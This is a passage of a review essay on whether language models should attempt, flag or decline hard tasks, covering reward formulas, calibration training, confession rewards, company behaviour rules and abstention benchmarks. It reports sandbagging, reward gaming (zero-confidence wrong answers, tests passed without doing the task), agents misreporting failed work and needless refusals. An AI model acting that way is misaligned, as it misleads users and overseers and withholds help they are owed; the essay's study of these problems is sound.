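The way a model refuses also affects how people react. Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one of them on technical limits. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked denials that redirected them to something else. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Participants responded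 best to partial compliance, which gave general information without actionable detail. That study covered potentially harmful requests, so it is only an analogy for tasks that are too hard for a model.

None of these studies measured whether users leave. Hallucinations may also drive people away. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative survey, found that 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust related to hallucinations. Some of them hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. But one participant who had become suspicious still used ChatGPT as much as before.

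### When a wrong attempt carries no warning

If a false "I can't" is a failure of honesty, so is a failed attempt that the model presents without a caveat, since both misinform the user. Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot for one man's birthday and received three different dates, all wrong. By giving each date without qualification, the chatbot also implied that it knew the answer.

Suppose a model can solve 30 of 100 tasks. If it answers "I can't" to all of them, 30 of its statements are false. If it attempts them all and presents every result as correct, 70 are false. By this count, which treats all false statements as equally bad, presenting every attempt as correct is more honest than always refusing only when the model can solve more than half the tasks.

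Users can't be relied on to catch the errors. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers, whether or not the wording marked them as certain. But explicit doubt can help. In another study that Nahar and colleagues cite, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' confidence in a model and their reliance on it.

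Preference data can make models less likely to give such warnings. Zhou and colleagues found that the human ratings used to train models were biased against uncertain wording. When they prompted models to state their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the incentive remains wherever developers train on ratings from people who prefer a confident answer and don't check it.

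A model can attach a warning to one part of a response, such as a line of code or a date, which is how *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* answers its own objection. A programmer who receives 200 lines of code with one flagged still has the other 199 and knows which line to check first.

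## The case for attempting and then reporting honestly

Supporters of a third view want a model to try harmless tasks even when it may fail, and then report accurately how the attempt went. They argue that a model can make more effort without becoming less honest, because a developer can train the work and the report separately. ProofCouncil's proof, which was openly presented as unfinished, fits this aim.

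### Scoring a flagged attempt

The attempt threshold derived earlier assumes that a model must either present its result as right or decline. A developer can add a flagged attempt, in which the model does the task and warns that the result may be wrong. Suppose a flagged success earns s and a flagged failure costs f. If p is again the probability of success, the expected reward for a flagged attempt is

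ps − (1 − p)f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has probability p = 0.3 of solving a task and the penalty for an unflagged error is λ = 1. An unflagged attempt has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and declining has a reward of 0, so the model should decline. But if the reward is 0.9 for a flagged success and −0.1 for a flagged failure, a flagged attempt averages 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, so the model should attempt the task and flag its answer.

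A flagged success is worth slightly less than an unflagged one because the user spends time checking it. A flagged failure does much less harm than an unflagged one because a user who expects errors is more likely to catch them. With these values, the best choice depends on p as follows.

| Probability of success | Unflagged attempt | Flagged attempt | Declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
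| 5% | −0.90 | −0.05 | 0 | Decline |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | Flagged attempt |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | Flagged attempt |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | Unflagged attempt |

A flagged attempt beats declining when p is above f / (s + f), which is 10% here. An unflagged attempt beats a flagged one when p is above (λ − f) / (λ − f + 1 − s), which is 90%. Without the flag, the model would attempt tasks when p is above 50% and decline everything below that.

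One objection is that a cautious model will flag every answer, which would make its warnings uninformative. Under the formulas, this would happen if a flagged success earned the full point, because flagging would never lower the model's score and it should flag every answer it isn't certain of. Cutting the reward for a flagged success to 0.5 lowers the upper threshold from 90% to 64%. A similar problem arises if a flagged failure carries no penalty, because the model should then attempt every task with any chance of success. The developer must now choose three numbers instead of one, and each choice requires a judgement about users' time and the harm that errors do.

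A flagged failure can also contain something useful, such as the first half of a proof, and deserve a reward above −0.1. But if every flagged failure earned a positive reward, a model could collect it by submitting worthless work and flagging it. The grader therefore has to recognise which unfinished work has value. CaRL, a training method, tries to accommodate such work with a "here is how far I got" format.

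### Training a confidence score

A simple flag can't distinguish a 15% chance of success from an 85% chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a number instead. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. An automatic check then marks the answer right (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0), and the model receives

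R = c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p, so a truthful score earns the most. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also has no reason to give a worse answer whose outcome is easier to predict. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

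RLCR contains the three-outcome reward with λ = 1 as a special case. An answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, the same as an unflagged attempt. An answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 either way, the same as declining. On the task with p = 0.3, the average reward is −0.40 for 100% confidence, 0 for 0%, and 0.09 for the truthful score of 30%. A truthful score earns p² on average, which is never negative, so attempting the task with a truthful score never earns less on average than declining.

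The result depends on the penalty having a limit. The logarithmic score, which forecasters also use, rewards truthful probabilities but can impose an unlimited penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that under this score a model could give deliberately wrong answers with almost no confidence. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt would earn about −0.31 on average under the logarithmic version, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Rewarding calibration alone creates the same incentive even with the Brier score, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about two earlier methods that did not reward correct answers.

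They tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewarded only right answers, on HotpotQA and six other test sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

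| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answers ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| **Six other test sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

The last column shows the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no help in deciding which answers to trust. RLCR made it informative and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, which supports the claim that effort and honesty need not conflict.

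The drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model can be well calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. Claiming 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question would give a Brier score of about 0.235, where lower is better. Ordinary training scored 0.37 and RLCR scored 0.21, so claiming 62% every time would have achieved most of the improvement. RLCR's confidence estimates do help to separate right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately.

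Training improved calibration much more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis, while using less than half as many tokens (the units of text a model produces).

On mathematics, RLCR again matched ordinary training in accuracy, at 72.7% against 72.9%, and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate model trained to judge the answers was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 78% against 67%. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suggest the fine-tuning may have made the model forget other skills.

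Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on unfamiliar subjects often remains poor, and that a model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other. These problems matter most when a user sets a strict confidence cut-off, which excluded many correct answers in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison. RLCR also marks answers only as right or wrong, so half a proof with an honest confidence score of 0% gets the same reward as no proof.

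### Rewarding a confession separately

RLCR uses one reward for both the answer and the model's confidence, which the model reports as a single number. But a model may need to admit more than its confidence, such as that it skipped a requirement, invented a source or wrote a program that passes the tests without doing the task. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) propose having the model write a separate confession that is rewarded only for honesty.

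Rewarding the confession separately from the work matters when admitting a shortcut would lower the score for the work. Suppose a grader awards 1 point to a program that works only on the test cases. If a single reward covers the whole response, a model that admits the shortcut loses the point, so training discourages the admission. Now suppose the confession has its own reward, 1 for an accurate account and 0 for a false one. The model keeps the point for the program whatever it admits, so its total is 2 if the confession is honest and 1 if it is false.

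The drawback is that the model still earns its point for the shortcut. The developer learns about the problem from the confession, but rewarding the confession doesn't discourage the shortcut. If the developer responded by deducting points from whatever work the model confesses to, the model would again have an incentive to hide its shortcuts.

A model can also game the confession if the grader is unreliable. If the grader misses 60% of false confessions, a false confession gets an average reward of 0.6, which is still less than the 1 point for an honest one. But if the grader also rejects half of all honest confessions because it can't confirm them, an honest confession averages only 0.5, less than a false one. Honesty gets the higher reward only when the grader accepts honest confessions more often than false ones.

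This is easier to ensure for code than for research mathematics. A grader can run a program on new inputs to check whether it works only on the tests, but it takes an expert to spot an invented theorem like the one in ChatGPT's proof.

### Requiring a refusal to name what is missing

Sometimes a model can't sensibly attempt a request, but it can still report why. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. A model could accurately reply "I don't know", but replying "you haven't defined y" also lets the user fix the question.

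They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, and fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 had generated. In the examples with unanswerable questions, the response declined and then named the missing information or asked for it. They followed this with reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the model received these rewards:

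| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training, to make the reward harder to game, and graded the final results with a different, stronger model, o4-mini. This makes it less likely that the trained model only learned to satisfy one judge, although both judges are language models and may make some of the same mistakes.

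On their test of about 2,900 questions, the method greatly improved responses to unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
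| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But Abstain-R1 was about ten points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and it said "I don't know" to one answerable question in five, compared with one in 200 for that version. Honesty and effort did conflict in this experiment. The penalty for needless refusals reduced the conflict considerably but did not remove it. Without the penalty, the model said "I don't know" to 36.2% of answerable questions.

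The bonus for a correct explanation had a modest effect, raising the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined and correctly explained from 50.2% to 55.1%. The written examples mattered far more. Reinforcement learning without them produced correct explanations on only 8.5% of these questions.

Abstain-R1 also doesn't help with questions that are answerable but too hard for the model. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, which reverses their order in the three-outcome reward. A model that recognises a question as answerable but has no idea of the answer therefore gets a better reward by guessing. A developer could ask for the same kind of explanation when a question is too hard for the model, as when ProofCouncil identified the inequality it couldn't prove. But the reference explanation would have to describe where a particular model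 got stuck, which changes from one attempt to the next.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both want a model to attempt what it can and disclose where it falls short. OpenAI's rules for agents focus on what the user has authorised, while Anthropic's focus on whether the model is open about the quality of its help.

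An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to OpenAI's rules, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The version from the previous October, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already tells the model how to handle an unclear request. It should give a solid answer or "a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When an agent can't finish a task within the limits the user has agreed to, it should tell the user and ask for approval to go further. The advice is more cautious when a mistake would be hard to undo. Before deleting a user's old emails, for example, the model should propose archiving them instead and show the user what it plans to change.

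*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules, rejects help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a model that helps with all or part of a task should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not "sandbag", which means deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the best the model can do. It need not give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping.

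That passage concerns a model that chooses to hold back. The rules on honesty are more relevant to a model that tries and fails. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* quotes two of them, under which Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". Claude should be honest because people need to be able to trust what AI systems say about themselves and about the world, according to another passage, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A model would break that trust by falsely claiming either that it can't do a task or that it has finished one.

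These rules set out how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. It says some behaviours, such as expressing calibrated uncertainty, often need their own training techniques. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

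OpenAI has measured the gap for its own models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 prompts covering every section of the rules that applies to text. GPT-4o complied on 72%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, and Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The scores combine honesty with other requirements, such as tone and political neutrality, and the prompts are simple exchanges with no agentic tasks. They therefore give little indication of how often an agent admits that it hasn't finished a task.

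An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), found compliance in a similar range for an earlier generation of models. It tested 16 models from six developers and reported average scores of 84% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The audit predates the 2026 constitution, and it also used a language model as the judge.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives more specific figures for recent Claude models. When a task called for a tool that was not available, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly in 84.8% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. When the prompt lacked necessary material, the figures were 93.8% and 80.8%. Models score well on these tests by admitting real limits, so the tests would not detect false denials like those that Hurst recorded. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes the opposite problem,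 in which Claude models behave as if they were sandbagging, and compares this to a parent who says the raisins have run out when the real reason is that the child has had enough.

### Whether users act on the warning

An honest report helps only if someone acts on it. In the example with p = 0.3, a flagged attempt earned 0.20 because the warned user was likely to catch an error. For a user who ignores the flag, the attempt is no better than an unflagged one, which earned −0.4. If a share h of users heed the warning, the average value is

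0.2h − 0.4(1 − h),

which is above zero only when h is more than two-thirds. If fewer users than that pay attention, declining is the better choice again.

The findings of Zhou and colleagues and the research that Nahar and colleagues cite give a mixed picture of how people respond to warnings. Neither shows what happens after months of use, when someone has seen hundreds of warnings and most of the flagged answers have turned out to be right. OpenAI warns of a related problem with agents in its rules. Users who are asked to confirm trivial actions could get used to approving every request automatically.

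Developers also have a commercial reason to remove warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. Removing a caveat that appears on every answer takes no information away from the user and may make the remaining caveats more noticeable. But users can't easily tell which caveats were unnecessary, and in the Chatbot Arena votes they tended to mark down qualified answers in general.

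A numerical score has an advantage here because software can act on it even if the user ignores it. A company could withhold answers with confidence scores below a chosen threshold, run extra tests on them or send them to a person. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

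## Whether models know what they can do, and which way they err

All three views require a model to know something about its own abilities. A model that should decline when its chance of success is below 50% has to estimate that chance. A model that attempts a task and then reports honestly has to notice when its work has failed. Even a model that attempts everything harmless has to know which tools it has. How urgent each view is depends on whether models more often give up too easily or attempt too much. If they already give up too easily, there is little point in teaching them to decline more.

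According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that, with the right prompt, larger models were better calibrated when estimating whether they were correct. Later experiments on coding tasks were less encouraging.

### Predicting success before starting

A model's estimates can be too high on average and still be useful. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and states a 90% chance of success on each of those and 80% on each of the others. It overestimates its success rate by 35 percentage points, yet its estimates separate the two groups perfectly. A developer could set a cut-off at 85%, so that the model attempts only the 50 tasks it can solve. If the model applied a 50% threshold by itself, it would attempt all 100.

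Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured how well models predict their own success and which way they err. They asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench in a single attempt. They warned the models that failing after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in a separate session.

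Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Barkan and colleagues measured this by how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at separating tasks. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to separate tasks better. Most Claude models still did this less well than several Llama and GPT models.

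Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its prediction. The results therefore describe quick judgements. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people, but they cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

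The newest models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same bias in newer models that had to predict their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, while the most overconfident, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its rate by 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their predictions by less than their success rates fell.

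### Whether experience of failure helps

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more selective about a kind of work after repeatedly failing at it, as a person probably would. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1 and declining earned nothing. This is the three-outcome reward with λ = 1, stated in the prompt instead of applied in training. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Its earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

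Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences to cover every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

The models differed widely in how much they learned. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Yet at the end, every model predicted a success rate above 50%, after a run of contracts in which it could not do half the tasks.

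The higher profits came mainly from declining more often, and only slightly from choosing better. To see how that affects over-abstention, suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are solvable.

| | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Profit | Solvable contracts declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before experience | 48 | 42 | $6 | 2 |
| After experience | 35 | 15 | $20 | 15 |

The model earns more because it avoids 27 failures, but it also turns down 13 more tasks it could have done. If half of all contracts are solvable and a model accepts half of all contracts, it declines as many solvable contracts as it accepts unsolvable ones. Sonnet 3.5 ended close to that point, so it must have made roughly equal numbers of the two errors. A general increase in caution corrected its bias toward attempting contracts, but also made it decline more that it could have solved.

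Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their estimates. In nearly every case, a model accepted a task if its stated chance of success was above some cut-off and declined if it was below. They conclude that models decide roughly rationally but go wrong because their estimates are too high. This may explain why the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 responded to stated penalties but still answered too often. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer will give it even when the threshold for answering is 90%.

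The models were also more cautious than their stated estimates justified, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. The prompt's instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing could also have caused this. The stated percentages may also be higher than whatever estimate drives the decision. In that case, a developer who compared the percentages with a threshold would get more overreach than one who let the model choose.

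### Predictions during a long task

A model that has worked on a problem for an hour has more evidence about its chances than one that has only read the description. To test whether models use that evidence, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require an agent to fix a reported fault in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

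Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. The final estimate was significantly better than the one after the first tool call at separating successes from failures in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

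The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative at first, then less so. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which distinguished those tasks early from the ones they would fail. On the tasks they would fail, confidence rose slowly but kept rising, so the two groups looked more alike by the later steps. A developer who wanted to stop hopeless attempts would have done better using an early estimate than a late one.

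These results are a problem for anyone who wants models to attempt a task and then report honestly, because an agent can sincerely report success on work that has failed. A more hopeful result is that several Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better once they had submitted their work and had to reflect on it. A separate review at the end, similar to the confession that Joglekar and colleagues propose, may therefore draw out information that the model doesn't use while working.

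### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model could correctly predict its own results without self-knowledge, just by recognising that a task is hard for AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this for behaviour instead of ability. They measured how models acted in nine evaluations, including ones on giving in to pushback and misusing tools, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced equally good predictions. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Training a model on its own record taught it some narrow self-predictions, but these did not transfer broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

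The contract experiment also can't rule out that models are judging how hard a task is in general, rather than whether they can do it themselves. To give every model a 50% chance of success, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with slight adjustments for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5. A model could tell these two sets apart using only a general sense of difficulty. The remaining 676 tasks, which some models solved and others failed, would have tested self-knowledge more directly.

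If models do rely on a general picture of AI systems, they could overestimate themselves where that picture is flattering and wrongly deny abilities where it is out of date. This would fit Hurst's hypothesis about the false denials of access to a clock, but neither Hurst nor Blandfort and Pawar tested that link.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* is the broadest test of whether models decline when they should, but most of its questions concern faults in the request instead of limits of the model. Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. A model should abstain if a question

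- has no known or agreed answer
- assumes something false
- concerns events after the model's training data ends
- depends on personal opinion
- omits a fact needed to work out the answer
- leaves it unclear what the user wants.

One user, for example, gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made similar questions from mathematics and science tests by deleting the information before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat, pointed out the problem with the question or answered only part of it. A model could therefore often have passed by attempting an answer with a caveat instead of refusing.

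The 20 models in the study were poor at recognising questions they should decline to answer on most of the datasets. They recognised almost all such questions in a set where the answers are unknown, but almost none in a medical set where information was missing. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correctly declined to answer about as often as the version with 8 billion.

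Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain when they should. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models these were built from, so differences in architecture or earlier training could not explain the results. Correct abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

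Results from the published training stages of another model, Tülu 3, suggest a cause. Fine-tuning on examples and then on human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, checkable answers makes models less likely to express doubt. The reasoning models often wrote about their uncertainty while working and then gave a definite answer, so at least some of the time they had detected the problem without reporting it. A prompt describing when to abstain also improved abstention, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty".

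Declining such questions is weak evidence that a model knows its own limits, as with Itai and colleagues' question about a novel that doesn't exist. A more capable model should decline fewer proofs, but it should still decline to calculate the dog's dose. *AbstentionBench* gives each question the same label for every model, so a model that truthfully said it couldn't answer a difficult but answerable physics question would be marked as abstaining wrongly.

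The study also provides little evidence about over-abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, because they found precision was generally high. But precision, the share of abstentions that are justified, depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones. With 1,000 of each, 600 of its 660 abstentions are justified, a precision of 91%. If users instead ask the same model 10,000 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, only 60 of its 660 abstentions are justified, a precision of 9%.

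### Correct, wrong and declined answers in 2026

Factual questions with known answers are a better test of whether a model declines at the limit of its own knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 such questions, in fields including law, health and software, without access to search. A model's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining scores zero, as in the three-outcome reward with λ = 1. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero.

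By October 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. It publishes accuracy, net scores and what it calls a hallucination rate, and the full breakdown can be calculated from these. The table also includes GPT-5.5, which was tested in April on the easier, original version.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
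|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

*Figures for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101% because of rounding.*

Fable 5.1's error rate is 15 points lower than GPT-5.5's, and 11 of those points correspond to more correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 32 points lower than GPT-5.5's, but only about two of those points correspond to more correct answers, and the rest to more declined or partial ones. Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, so error rates alone could mislead readers about which model knows the most.

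Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For every 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earned one point, the two would tie when a wrong answer lost slightly more than half a point. Users would do better with Fable if they could check answers easily, and with Carbon otherwise.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* answer correctly. The Decoder reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis had the model at 61% correct in August, so it would have answered about 20% of all questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about as many. A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. The lowest in August was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly everything it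 couldn't answer.

Anthropic's recent models have moved toward answering more questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers pre-release tests, reports 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and a 6% higher hallucination rate. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 declined about 17 fewer questions per hundred and gained almost two correct answers for each added error. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model recognized that it was unsure but still answered confidently.

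The change from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 brought less benefit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was lower by less than the margin of error, so the added errors must have roughly offset the added correct answers. The older model's caution would have been worth more under any penalty larger than one point per error.

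### Which error is more common

On closed-book facts, these figures show that some models answer wrongly more often than they decline needlessly. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions and left at most 10% unanswered. Even if it had known the answer to every question it declined, wrong answers would outnumber needless abstentions by two to one. On the same assumption, the ratio for GPT-5.5 would be six to one.

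It is unclear which error is more common in more cautious models. Carbon was wrong on about 5% of questions and declined or partly answered 37%. If it could have answered more than one in eight of those correctly, over-abstention would be its more common error. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in October, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It therefore answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and must have declined or partly answered roughly half.

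Artificial Analysis doesn't report how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, a little over 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were correct. At that rate, Carbon would needlessly decline about 3.5 of every hundred questions, compared with the 4.6 it gets wrong. Carbon may well differ from GPT-5-mini, but a model known mainly for making few mistakes could needlessly decline questions about as often as it answers them wrongly.

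On coding and other agentic tasks, models' predictions are overconfident, erring toward attempting too much. Overconfidence leads to overreach only if the model also presents its failed work as successful. Few studies directly count both overreach and over-abstention, but CaRL's developers found 20% overreach and 3.4% over-abstention. On unanswerable questions, the models in *AbstentionBench* mostly erred by answering, but those models date from 2025 or earlier.

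No comparable error rate exists for false denials of tool access, such as those Hurst recorded. Some tests reward needless caution. One of Anthropic's tests for agents includes only cases where the right decision is not to act. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant, not more thorough. Most counts also leave out partial solutions. AA-Omniscience separates partial answers from wrong ones but scores them no higher than refusals.

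## Why supervised training on "I don't know" spreads to solvable tasks

Fine-tuning a model on examples that say "I don't know" can make it decline questions it could have answered, as well as ones it would get wrong. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that such training lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, from 45% to 29%. They blame the drop on contradictions in the training labels.

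### The standard recipe

The usual method follows R-Tuning, which appeared in 2024:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program compares each response with the known answer.
3. Right answers stay in the training set, and "I don't know" replaces the wrong ones.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting mixture.

With a single try, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of being labelled "I don't know". Yang and colleagues reduced this noise by using ten tries.

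Neither version gives a reason for declining, so the model has only the labels to learn from. It may learn to say "I don't know" only when it is uncertain. But it may also link the response to something broader, such as a subject or a style of question, and then it will decline solvable questions that share that feature.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

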